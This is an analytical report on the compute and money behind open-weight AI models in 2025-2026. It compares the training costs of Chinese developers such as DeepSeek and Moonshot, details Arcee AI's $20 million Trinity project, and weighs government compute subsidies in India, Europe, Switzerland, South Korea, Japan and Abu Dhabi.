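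In April, Moonshot said K2.6 beat GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on several benchmarks (SiliconANGLE, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi-K2.6 model with 1T parameters, attention optimizations*, 2026). DeepSeek's comparison partly supports this. K2.6 scored 58.6% on SWE-Pro, a set of hard software tasks, while both American models scored between 57% and 58%. But on Apex, a very hard math test, it solved only 24.0% of the problems, compared with 54.1% for GPT-5.4 and 60.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

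Within hours of its launch on July 16, Kimi K3 led WebDev Arena, where people compare websites built by two models without knowing which model made which. No open model had led it before, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* lists K3's rating as 1,678 and that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as 1,634. Under the usual rating formula, a 44-point lead means winning about 56% of direct comparisons, so K3 was only slightly ahead, and only at this kind of task.

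K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot's announcement (Kimi, 2026). At launch, Moonshot hadn't disclosed how many were active but said the model was sparser than its predecessor, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. If K3 uses at most the same share of its parameters per token as K2, fewer than 90 billion are active. Pretraining on as many tokens as V4-Pro would then take up to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or about $29 million at V3's speed and price. The number of tokens is a guess, so this estimate shows only the likely scale.

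Moonshot also credits better methods, which it says made K3's training about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. If that is right, matching K3 with the older methods would have taken up to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Z.ai, MiniMax and Alibaba

Z.ai's GLM-5.1 performed about as well as K2.6 and V4-Pro on several of DeepSeek's agent tests. It scored 58.4% on SWE-Pro but only 11.5% on Apex, so it was much further behind in hard math than in software. The research spending reported in Z.ai's listing documents predates the GLM-5 series and can't be attributed to it.

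MiniMax published a cost for the reinforcement learning stage of M1, its June 2025 reasoning model. That stage took three weeks on 512 H800s, or 258,000 GPU-hours, and cost $530,000, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM*. As with R1, the figure excludes the cost of the base model. MiniMax had first trained an earlier model on another 7.5 trillion tokens, which would cost about $3.4 million at V3's speed and price. A better guide to what a developer needs is the $141 million MiniMax spent on all research compute over roughly the year in which it made M1.

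Unlike a startup, Alibaba owns one of China's largest cloud businesses. The largest open-weight model in its Qwen3 series, released in April 2025, has 22 billion active parameters and was trained on about 36 trillion tokens. Training it took about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $8 million on the same assumptions. In February 2025, Alibaba had announced plans to invest at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Much of that spending serves cloud customers, but Qwen's researchers don't depend on a startup's funding to get chips.

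### The models compared

The costs marked "estimated" in the table assume $2 per H800-hour and V3's training speed, and they cover little or no reinforcement learning.

| Model | Date | Parameters (active) | Training FLOP | Final run | Main funding | Compared with closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion (37 billion) | 3.3 × 10^24 | $5.6 million, reported | High-Flyer | Similar to GPT-4o, then seven months old |
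| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion (37 billion) | V3's, plus reinforcement learning | $0.3 million on top of V3, reported | High-Flyer | Similar to o1 in math, behind in factual knowledge |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 235 billion (22 billion) | 4.8 × 10^24 | $8 million, estimated | Alibaba | Similar to Gemini 2.5 Pro in coding, behind in math |
| MiniMax-M1 | June 2025 | 456 billion (46 billion) | 2.1 × 10^24, plus the earlier model's | $0.5 million for reinforcement learning, reported | Investors; stock listing in January 2026 | Behind o3 on most tests |
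| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | 5.8 × 10^24 | $9 million, estimated | Investors; $500 million in December 2025 | 1.8 points below GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | – | – | – | Investors; stock listing in January 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.4 on SWE-Pro, far behind in hard math |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 9.7 × 10^24 | $16 million, estimated | High-Flyer; $7.4 billion round in June 2026 | 3 to 6 months behind in reasoning, by its own estimate |
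| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | up to 1.8 × 10^25, a guess | up to $29 million, a guess | Investors | Ahead of Claude Fable 5 on WebDev Arena |

The final training runs got larger, but even the one for K3 probably cost less than a fifth of the $165 million that a 10^26 FLOP run would have cost at March's contract price.

### How much cheap compute mattered

The fall in GPU prices reduced V3's training cost much less than the model's design did. The reported GPU-hours would have cost $8.5 million at the early-2023 contract price of $3.05 per GPU-hour and $4.7 million at the low of $1.70, a saving of $3.8 million. At $2, using as many GPU-hours as Llama 3.1-405B would have cost $62 million, about $56 million more than V3's training. Llama's design was expensive to train, however, and a comparison with another mixture-of-experts model would show a smaller difference.

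DeepSeek didn't benefit much from falling GPU rents because it mostly ran its own data centers. High-Flyer had bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the United States restricted chip exports to China. Nvidia later sold the H800, which met the first restrictions, but the United States banned its export to China too in 2023. According to The Decoder, Nvidia says it delivered DeepSeek's H800s before that ban took effect. A company that started in 2024 with the same methods and budget could not have legally bought the same chips in China.

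According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, DeepSeek's chief executive said in 2024 that money had never been the problem, but that bans on advanced chips were. DeepSeek's budget B was large enough to train a near-frontier model, but the number of chips G limited it.

The compute shortage probably affected research and customer service more than final training runs. If DeepSeek really had 10,000 H800s, it could have pretrained V4-Pro on them in about 33 days. But Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscriptions after K3's launch because it lacked compute, and DeepSeek left gaps in its model comparison because Moonshot's and Z.ai's services were too busy to respond. Many of DeepSeek's long queries to GPT-5.4 also failed, so busy servers alone aren't proof that export controls were to blame.

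Chinese chips could relieve the shortage. In early 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had done very little with Huawei's Ascend chips. By 2026 DeepSeek had tested part of V4's software on them, and *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes training V4 models further on a large Ascend system. Further training is easier than pretraining a model from scratch, but it can use a lot of compute. The price of Ascend capacity depends on how many chips Huawei can make and how well they work, so a glut of Nvidia chips in America would affect it only indirectly.

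MiniMax and Z.ai depend more on rental prices. MiniMax uses only cloud services for its research compute, and Z.ai relies mainly on outside suppliers, according to Denain and Wu. MiniMax spent $180 million on compute in the first nine months of 2025, out of about $314 million in total spending. If it had faced the American price rise of 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, the same compute would have cost $69 million more, raising the total by 22%. MiniMax could probably have covered the increase with its investors' money, but it might have had to run fewer experiments.

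Chinese developers kept releasing stronger models despite the rise in American compute rents. V4-Pro and K2.6 came out in April 2026 and K3 in July. However, most of the training for V4-Pro and K2.6 may have happened before prices peaked, and older contracts may have protected their developers. The effect of higher rents would show up later, mostly at companies that must renew contracts without a hedge fund, a cloud business or a new funding round to pay for them.

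## Budgets and results of smaller developers outside China

Arcee AI, a startup in San Francisco, had $30 million in the bank in July 2025, when it decided to train large models from scratch. MiniMax spent almost five times that amount on research compute in about a year. Few small developers outside China have published as much about their chips, data and spending as Arcee, so this section covers its budget in detail.

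### From tuning to pretraining

Arcee started in 2023 by tuning other developers' open-weight models for business customers. Lucas Atkins, its chief technology officer, told Interconnects that 64 H100s were enough for this work. Then Meta backed away from open-weight models. Most of the best remaining ones were Chinese, and many of Arcee's American customers refused to use Chinese models. Because its business depended on what other companies released, Arcee decided to make its own models.

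The compute for tuning an existing model can cost almost nothing. *Nous Research Releases Arete-27B* (Razzaq, 2026) describes a model that Nous Research made by tuning an Alibaba model on 52.8 million tokens. By the usual formula, one pass over that text takes about 9 × 10^18 FLOP, or six hours on a single H100 at 40% utilization. At November's price, that costs less than $20, though making the examples and testing the model would have cost much more.

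Another small company, RadixArk, tuned the same Alibaba model for coding, using only reinforcement learning. Le Fil IA's *RadixArk lance DaisyRose-27B, un modèle de 27 milliards de paramètres* (2026) gives RadixArk's own test results. The tuned model scored 90.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, compared with 89.2% for the original. On one difficult test of command-line work, the score rose from 5.6% to 12.0%. Most of the model's ability still came from training that Alibaba had paid for.

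### Where Arcee's $20 million went

*Arcee AI trained four models for $20 million* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that Arcee planned to spend 65% to 70% of its cash on the new models. The total it had raised is less clear. VentureBeat first reported $29.5 million, including a $24 million round in 2024, and later reported just under $50 million. The higher figure is more consistent with Arcee still having $30 million after two years in business.

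In a statement quoted by Interconnects, Arcee said that $20 million covered compute, salaries, data, storage and operations for four models. *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that these were the company's entire 2025 lineup. VentureBeat instead attributes the whole $20 million to the final run of the largest model, Trinity Large. That run took about 1.6 million GPU-hours, so Arcee would have had to pay over $12 per GPU-hour, more than the same chips cost even in the shortage of late 2026.

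Three of the four models are called Trinity, and the fourth is presumably AFM-4.5B, a small model that Arcee released in July 2025. All three Trinity models are mixtures of experts. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) gives their chips and token counts. The training times come from Atkins and, for Large, from The Decoder.

| Model | Parameters (active) | Tokens | FLOP | Chips | Days | GPU-hours |
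|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Nano | 6 billion (1 billion) | 10 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 512 H200s | 30 | 0.37 million |
| Trinity Mini | 26 billion (3 billion) | 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10^23 | 512 H200s | 45 | 0.55 million |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion (13 billion) | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 2,048 B300s | 33 | 1.62 million |

The GPU-hour figures for Nano and Mini may be too high, because both runs started on smaller clusters. Arcee built Mini mainly to test its methods before the expensive run, and trained Nano because it had spare compute.

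Large's run achieved about 10% utilization, if a B300 has the same 16-bit peak speed as a B200. DeepSeek-V3's run averaged 35%, and at that rate Arcee would have needed less than a third of the GPU-hours. Atkins said the team knew it wasn't getting the most out of the B300s, which were so new that much of the software didn't fully support them. The data center took the cluster offline for a couple of days to fix bugs, and some chips failed repeatedly. Large's design probably lowered utilization too, because each token uses a small fraction of the model's parameters.

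The first ten days of training Large went badly. In most layers, each token goes to four of 256 experts, and the software has to spread the tokens evenly across the experts. After about a trillion tokens, some experts were overloaded, others had collapsed, and the model stopped improving. Arcee tried several fixes separately, but the problem kept coming back. With little time left, it made six changes at once, and the next run was stable. One change replaced 8-bit arithmetic with the slower BF16 format, so a developer with only one chance at a run may have to forgo the savings from 8-bit arithmetic.

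### Staff and data

Arcee has about 30 employees, and 13 of them worked on the models every day. At the older median of $330,000 a year per researcher, all 30 would cost about $5 million for six months. This estimate is probably a little high, since not all of them are researchers.

The 13 also had help from two companies. Prime Intellect, which developed the INTELLECT models, managed the clusters, and DatologyAI prepared all the pretraining data. Sirovatka and colleagues credit seven people at Prime Intellect and 30 at DatologyAI. A small developer can therefore buy some of the expertise it lacks, provided another company has it.

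DatologyAI also generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, mostly by having models rewrite good web pages and code. The compute required depends on the size of those models. A model with 3 billion active parameters would have needed about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, but one with 30 billion would have needed over a third as much compute as Large's pretraining. Neither company has disclosed what Arcee paid for the data. DatologyAI can sell similar data to other customers, so the price may have been well below the cost of producing it.

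Arcee saved on research by using methods that had already worked for others. It spent about two months reading papers and choosing a design. It adapted DeepSeek's method for balancing experts, and it chose Muon, a newer optimizer, partly because Moonshot had just used it for Kimi K2.

The $20 million excludes a substantial amount of lost revenue. Arcee turned away most customer work during the project because the same researchers would have had to do it.

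### The same project at other prices

Arcee hasn't published the hourly prices it paid. For 2025, the table below uses October's H100 contract low of $1.70 an hour, adjusted for each chip's peak speed: $1.70 for an H200 and $3.91 for a B300. For November 2026, it uses Ornn's index prices of $6.88 and $10.87, respectively. The last column assumes Arcee instead used H100s at $2.95 an hour, with the same utilization.

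| Item | 2025 low | Same chips, November 2026 | H100s, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano and Mini | $1.6 million | $6.3 million | $2.7 million |
| Ten days of failed runs | $1.9 million | $5.3 million | $3.3 million |
| Trinity Large pretraining | $6.3 million | $17.6 million | $11.0 million |
| Staff for six months | $5.0 million | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Everything else | $5.2 million | $5.2 million | $5.2 million |
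| Total | $20 million | $39 million | $27 million |

"Everything else" is Arcee's $20 million minus the other rows. It has to cover data, storage, later tuning and the fourth model. The table adds the ten bad days to the 33, but Arcee doesn't make clear whether the 33 already include them.

Arcee probably paid more than the price in the 2025 column, because B300s were new and it rented them for a short time. If it spent nothing on "everything else", it could have paid up to about 50% more per hour. The same project would then have cost $34 million in November 2026 instead of $39 million. Both totals exceed the $30 million Arcee had. The increase is partly exaggerated, because Ornn's index and one-year contract prices measure different things.

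Arcee might have managed the project on H100s, but it would have cost $27 million, or 90% of the company's cash. Arcee would also have needed about 4,700 H100s to finish Large as quickly, and many providers had none left in 2026.

The length of the rental mattered more than the hourly price. Renting 2,048 B300s for a year at $3.91 an hour would have cost $70 million, more than twice what Arcee had. Atkins said that finding the cluster took a long time and that Arcee had never signed a large commitment before. At November 2026 prices, renting the same cluster for a year would have cost about $195 million.

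The table also gives a rough idea of how much extra compute Arcee needed. The runs listed add up to 1.6 times the cost of Large's successful pretraining. Even if all of "everything else" was compute, the multiplier would be only 2.4. That is well below the four to ten times estimated for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, though Arcee's figure comes from a single project that relied heavily on published methods. Arcee was also lucky that its six changes worked, because it could not have afforded many more failed runs.

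### How good Trinity Large is

Arcee designed Trinity Large in the summer of 2025 to compete with Z.ai's GLM-4.5, knowing that Trinity Large would come out half a year later. Sirovatka and colleagues report that its base model roughly matches GLM-4.5's, with about 40% as many active parameters.

Arcee's January 2026 release was much weaker than the best models then available, because pretraining had used up most of the cluster time. Arcee had tuned it on only 20 billion tokens, according to Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview*. It scored 63.3% on GPQA Diamond and 24.4% on the AIME 2025 math competition. Later training raised scores substantially, as Atkins reported about 75% and the mid-80s on the same tests for a reasoning version still in training.

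Arcee wanted another month of reinforcement learning for that version. A month on half the cluster would take about 740,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $2.9 million at the assumed 2025 price or $8 million at November's. The $20 million figure, which Arcee announced before the training had finished, probably doesn't include this cost.

The unfinished reasoning version of Arcee's model was borderline near-frontier. OpenAI's o1, one of the best public models a year earlier, had scored 75.7% on GPQA Diamond in the comparison DeepSeek published with R1. However, GPQA Diamond is only one test, and Arcee had not yet released the model. By the end of May 2026, a model had to match o3 to be near-frontier, and Kimi K2.5 had matched it in January.

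OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, also an open-weight model from a moderate training run, took 2.1 million H100-hours, while Large's pretraining used the equivalent of about 3.7 million. Yet OpenAI reported a GPQA Diamond score of 80.1% for gpt-oss in August 2025, five months before Arcee's release. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, 250 times Arcee's budget for all four of its models. It could also use its own stronger models to produce training data. Nvidia's open Nemotron models also benefit from a rich company's research, so the cost of their final runs is a poor guide to what a startup would need.

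The table sorts the models by what they show about their developers. None is known to have used 10^25 FLOP.

| Model | Pretrained by its developer | Result | Near-frontier at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large, reasoning version (Arcee, January 2026) | yes | About 75% on GPQA Diamond | Borderline |
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI, August 2025) | yes | 80.1% on GPQA Diamond | Yes, with a leading lab's research |
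| Covenant-72B (2026) | yes | Similar to Llama 2 70B from 2023 | No, but strong for training over the internet |
| DaisyRose-27B (RadixArk, November 2026) | no | 90.7% on GPQA Diamond | Strong for its size, but mostly Alibaba's work |

### Other small developers

The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI trains its OLMo models from scratch and publishes both the training data and the weights. Nathan Lambert, who worked on OLMo and interviewed Arcee, said that training a one-billion-parameter version took about eleven days on 128 H100s. That is roughly 34,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $57,000 at $1.70 per GPU-hour and $100,000 at $2.95. A price change of this size would affect how many experiments the institute could run, but would hardly affect whether it could train such a model. Models this small are valuable for research but far from the frontier.

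Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 took about as much compute as Trinity Nano, so it is not near-frontier either. Prime Intellect gained experience with a run more than 20 times larger by managing Arcee's clusters.

The French company Mistral has had trouble combining open models with its investors' need for revenue. Atkins recalled that it tried selling closed versions before returning to a fully open license. Lambert found surprisingly few downloads of Mistral's large model, though he suspected the count missed some versions. Even a developer that can afford to train a model may struggle to earn enough from it to pay for the next one.

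Reflection AI has far more money to spend than Arcee. It agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month to rent chips, and each month's payment is more than seven times what Arcee spent on all four models. The rental is evidence of Reflection's budget, but it doesn't show whether the company can train a near-frontier model.

Investors have been reluctant to fund some of these companies. Arcee's chief executive, Mark McQuade, said nearly every leading venture capital firm had turned it down, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by ifeng in August 2026. A month later, Arcee raised at least $150 million, Garfinkle reports, at a valuation of $1 billion before the new money. By then, it had shown it could train a large model. Cheap compute in 2025 may therefore have mattered most for Arcee's first big model, which it had to pay for before investors were willing to back the company.

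McQuade says he wants to catch up with Chinese open models, and in September he named Z.ai's GLM Flash as the one to beat. With $150 million, Arcee could probably afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP. On H100s at $2.95 an hour and 40% utilization, the run would cost $21 million, or $83 million if development brought total compute to four times that of the final run. But at the 10% utilization that Trinity Large achieved, the final run alone would cost $83 million, and the total would exceed $150 million even if development only doubled the compute. Doubling utilization from 10% to 20% would save Arcee more than it would save if H100 prices returned to their 2025 low.

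## Government-subsidized computing and national model builders

Arcee had to pay for its first large model before leading investors were willing to back it. Several governments now try to help developers at that stage by giving them computing time or paying part of its cost.

A compute subsidy is a price cut for selected users. If a developer needs h GPU-hours at market price p, and the government pays a share s of the price on up to Q hours, then

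cost to the developer = p × h − s × p × min(h, Q)

The cap Q can matter more than the discount s. A training run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 7 million H100-hours, which would cost $21 million at November's price of $2.95 per hour. A 40% discount on all those hours would save $8.3 million. An allowance of 50,000 free hours, which is common in Europe, would save less than $150,000.

A subsidy for a Swiss or Korean team lowers that team's costs but not OpenAI's, whereas a fall in market prices lowers both. The subsidy also usually includes access to chips, so it can help a developer that has money but can't find a cluster. But officials have to pick the right developers.

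### India's cheap hours

Under the IndiaAI Mission, private companies supply GPUs and the government pays part of users' fees. The mission has a budget of ₹10,372 crore, about $1.2 billion at ₹85 to the dollar. According to Digital India, a government site, start-ups and academics can use a pool of more than 38,000 GPUs.

Business Standard gives the price as around ₹65 (about $0.76) per GPU-hour. According to veda.ng, a personal site that cites the government's tender results, that is the rate for weaker chips such as Nvidia's L4, not for training chips. In May 2025 the lowest bids for an H100 were ₹153 an hour on demand and ₹134.10 by the month, or about $1.80 and $1.58. If the standard 40% subsidy comes off those bids, the user pays roughly $1 an hour. Start-ups building foundation models can get a 100% subsidy, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission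 to Start-ups*.

Most subsidized projects are small. ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that the Indian government had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects by July, an average of about 39,000 each. The government had also selected 20 proposals for Indian models, including two models by the start-up Sarvam with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters.

Sarvam received far more than the average. Outlook Business reports that it got 4,096 H100s and a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore toward a cost of ₹246.71 crore (40%). At the monthly bid price, ₹246.71 crore buys about 18 million GPU-hours, or six months on the whole cluster. Those GPU-hours are twice the total ANI reports for all 237 projects, so the official total probably excludes Sarvam's cluster.

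The government may receive shares in return for its support. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that the government planned to convert the support into equity when Sarvam raised $300 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion. A 2% stake would be worth $30 million, about the full cost of the cluster.

Many of the pool's GPUs have gone unused. According to veda.ng, which cites an Economic Times report, suppliers had committed 33,099 GPUs, but the mission had assigned only 12,638 and users were running 7,418. Suppliers can also now earn more elsewhere, since an H100 that rents for ₹153 an hour in India could rent for well over ₹200 at November's international price. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported in October that suppliers might sell to foreign companies. A fixed low price is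 hard to sustain in a shortage unless the government makes up the difference.

### Europe's supercomputers and gigafactories

The European Union offers time on public supercomputers through EuroHPC, its joint supercomputing body, which is setting up 19 "AI factories". Time is free for small AI companies, and other businesses can pay for what they use, according to the supercomputer center LUMI. The quickest route gives up to 50,000 GPU-hours over at most three months, with approval in four working days, according to EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*. That is plenty for tuning a model, but a 10^25 FLOP training run needs 140 times as much.

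Larger projects can apply for up to a year of access. IT4Innovations' *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025) gave a ceiling of 2.4 million GPU-hours. A copy of the call on Granted AI, a grants site, lists a ceiling of 4.6 million on MareNostrum 5, a machine in Barcelona with a version of the H100. But it also limits each project to 339,000 hours a month, or 4.1 million a year. That is equivalent to running about 460 chips continuously. A 10^25 FLOP training run would take 21 months at that rate, and the model would be out of date by the time it was finished.

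EuroHPC has also held competitions with bigger prizes. In an earlier one, four start-ups shared 8 million GPU-hours, according to LUMI. The 2026 Frontier AI Grand Challenge, described in Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"* (2026), offered a single winner up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing resources for one year. Entrants needed a record of building models above 100 billion parameters, and the winner has to build an open model with at least 400 billion. In June the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). Domyn had already released models of 263 billion and 355 billion parameters, according to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*.

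Neither the rules nor the announcement gives the prize in GPU-hours. A 2.5% share would cover a 10^25 FLOP run if EuroHPC had the equivalent of about 32,000 H100s running all year. Its biggest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 chips of that generation, so the prize is probably close to one such run, with little left for experiments. The size requirement is also a poor guide to compute, since Arcee's Trinity Large also has 400 billion parameters and its pretraining took only 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

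The planned gigafactories would be much bigger. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes up to seven sites, which private consortia would build and run. Public bodies would be the first big customers, buying computing time in advance, and EuroHPC expects this to attract more than €20 billion of private money. Non-binding slides on the Polish government's site, gov.pl, give a minimum size at opening of 25,000 H100-equivalents for a medium site and 40,000 for a large one. A medium site could finish a 10^25 FLOP training run in 12 days if one developer used the whole site.

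No developer can use an AI gigafactory yet. Tenders for the large sites closed on December 3, and EuroHPC has extended the deadline for the medium ones to February 2027 because member states needed more time to commit money, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Sites should open within 18 months of selection, probably in the second half of 2028.

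Germany's innovation agency SPRIND offers cash instead. Teams in its €125 million competition can get up to €26.5 million each over two years, according to The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition*. The full amount would pay for one final training run of 10^25 FLOP at current prices, with little left for staff and experiments. SPRIND hopes the winners will then raise €1 billion each from investors.

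### Switzerland's Apertus

Switzerland has gone furthest with a public supercomputer. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing center CSCS trained Apertus on Alps, which has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining an H100-class GPU with a central processor. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the larger model has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, using 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP and about 6 million GPU-hours. The GPU-hour figure excludes failures and slow early stretches. The team's estimate of 90 days on 4,096 chips, which includes overheads, comes to 8.8 million GPU-hours. Renting 8.8 million GPU-hours on contract in the spring of 2025 would have cost $16 million to $19 million.

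*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how much work the machine needed first. CSCS had built it for many kinds of science, including weather forecasting, and had never run a full training job of this size on it. Reading the training data overloaded the shared storage until engineers moved the data to faster disks. Web crawlers checking which sites had opted out of AI training sent so many requests that internet providers mistook the traffic for an attack. CSCS engineers also had to write new low-level code for one part of the model. Staff from Nvidia and the computer maker HPE are among the paper's coauthors. A start-up with the same free computing hours but no such help might have wasted many of them.

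In October 2026 the team released Apertus 1.5, which can also process images and sound. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, report an allocation of 9 million GPU-hours. They continued training the existing models, using another 2 trillion tokens for the 70-billion-parameter model and another 4 trillion for the 8-billion-parameter one. By the usual formula this took about 10^24 FLOP, or roughly 0.9 million GPU-hours at the first run's speed. Most of the allocation must therefore have gone to experiments and later tuning, unless some of it went unused.

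The table gives some of their scores for models before tuning, in percent. The multilingual column averages six tests.

| Model | Developer | General knowledge (MMLU) | Harder knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Competition math | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 70B | Swiss public institutions | 67.0 | 43.8 | 32.7 | 52.3 |
| EuroLLM 22B | European universities and companies | 62.9 | 36.8 | 24.8 | 49.3 |
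| K2-V2 70B | State-funded university in Abu Dhabi | 70.5 | 45.4 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| OLMo 3 32B | Allen Institute for AI | 71.4 | 48.0 | 46.1 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Alibaba | 84.9 | 78.0 | 72.0 | 53.6 |

Alibaba's model leads every column despite having far fewer parameters than Apertus, and it isn't the strongest Chinese open model. Apertus trails partly because its developers accept limits on training data that Alibaba doesn't. They use only openly available data, leave out anything with a restrictive license, and remove pages whose owners have since opted out.

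### South Korea's knockout competition

South Korea gives a few teams large clusters and drops the weakest at each stage. The project started in June 2025 with five teams and a target of at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). In August 2026 the science ministry cut the field to LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage. They would get about 1,000 B200 GPUs in the second half of the year, up from about 768 in the first (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*).

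The cost indicates that each team gets its own 1,000 chips rather than sharing them. A ministry official put six months' rent at about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*. For 1,000 chips per team, that is $6.80 per chip-hour, close to Ornn's B200 price of $6.38 in late August. If the three teams shared 1,000 chips, the price would be $20, about three times Ornn's. Each team therefore gets about 4.4 million B200-hours, equivalent to 10 million H100-hours.

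The ministry eliminated Motif Technologies, the team with the best benchmark score. The start-up, which joined after the first round, scored 47 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, the tenth-best result in the world and the best from outside the United States and China. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports scores of 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. Benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points. Experts and users awarded the rest, and the ministry found Motif's model less usable. Some people suspected Motif of training its model for the benchmark, but 안 reports that Artificial Analysis found no evidence of systematic memorization. Motif objected to its elimination.

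The ministry's choice is reasonable if the ministry wants models that companies and public offices will use, but the choice looks like a mistake if the goal is to increase the number of near-frontier developers.

### Japan and Abu Dhabi

Japan's GENIAC program, which the economy ministry started in 2024, helps selected developers pay for compute in funding rounds that last about six months. In the first round, Preferred Networks trained PLaMo-100B from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, using about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The company reported results competitive with GPT-4 on Japanese tasks, but the training run used only about an eighth of the compute of a 10^25 FLOP run.

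Abu Dhabi funds its developers directly. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state research body, trained Falcon 180B in 2023 on 3.5 trillion tokens, using about 7 million A100 GPU-hours rented from Amazon. The training run took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, more than DeepSeek used for V3 over a year later, and Falcon was among the strongest open models when it came out. The institute had trained at near-frontier scale, but its new models through 2025 had 34 billion parameters or fewer.

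### Trained from scratch or built on foreign weights

A government that pays for a national model usually wants one that doesn't depend on another country's weights. But adapting foreign weights is much cheaper, which creates a strong temptation to be vague about whether a model was adapted or trained from scratch.

In January 2026, two companies in the Korean project faced disputes over whether they had built their models independently. Naver Cloud had used weights from Alibaba's Qwen for its image encoder, the part that converts pictures into a form the model can process. Naver argued that it had built the core of the model itself and could replace the encoder, but the ministry decided that the model didn't meet the project's independence rules and eliminated Naver Cloud. Upstage was accused of building its model on one by Z.ai and responded by opening its training records to inspection.

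Training records are good evidence of whether a model was trained from scratch. A model that starts from random weights gives every token roughly the same probability. With Apertus 1.0's vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, its first loss should therefore be near ln(131,072), or 11.8, and then fall steeply. A model that starts from downloaded weights usually begins with a far lower loss. Apertus's developers also release intermediate checkpoints, data and code, so outsiders can check its training history. Sharing a foreign model's design doesn't show that a model started from that model's weights, since developers everywhere copy published designs.

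In India, debate has shifted from how Sarvam trains its models to how it runs its business. Its early model, Sarvam-M, was a tuned version of a Mistral model, but *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) describes its newer models as trained from scratch in India. In November 2026, Sarvam announced that it would also run open-weight models for customers, including Chinese ones. Critics asked whether public money had paid for this. The government denied any misuse, and Sarvam said the service runs on GPUs it bought with private money, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala.

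### Do subsidies create capable developers?

The table compares the compute available to one project with the 7 million H100-hours needed for a 10^25 FLOP training run. The figures for Sarvam and South Korea are the estimates above.

| Project | What the developer pays | Allocation | H100-hours | Runs of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average IndiaAI project | 60% of the bid price, or nothing | 39,000 GPU-hours | 39,000 at most | 0.006 |
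| EU Fast Lane, maximum | Nothing, for small AI companies | 50,000 GPU-hours | 50,000 at most | 0.007 |
| EU Large Scale on MareNostrum 5, maximum | Nothing, for small AI companies | 339,000 GPU-hours a month for a year | 4.1 million | 0.6 |
| Apertus 1.5 | Nothing | 9 million GPU-hours | 9 million | 1.3 |
| Each Korean team | Nothing | About 1,000 B200s for six months | 10 million | 1.4 |
| Sarvam | 60% of the cost | 4,096 H100s for about six months | 18 million | 2.6 |

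The most widely available subsidies are far too small to train a large model. Each of the three largest allocations could supply enough compute for a 10^25 FLOP training run, but not for its experiments as well. If a project needs four times as much compute in total as its final run uses, a Korean team could do a final run of about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and Sarvam could do one of 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

Those runs would still be big enough to matter, since they are about as large as the ones used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.5. Apertus 1.0, released nine months after V3 and four months before K2.5, took more compute than either model. Yet even its improved successor is well behind a 27-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, a gap that compute can't explain.

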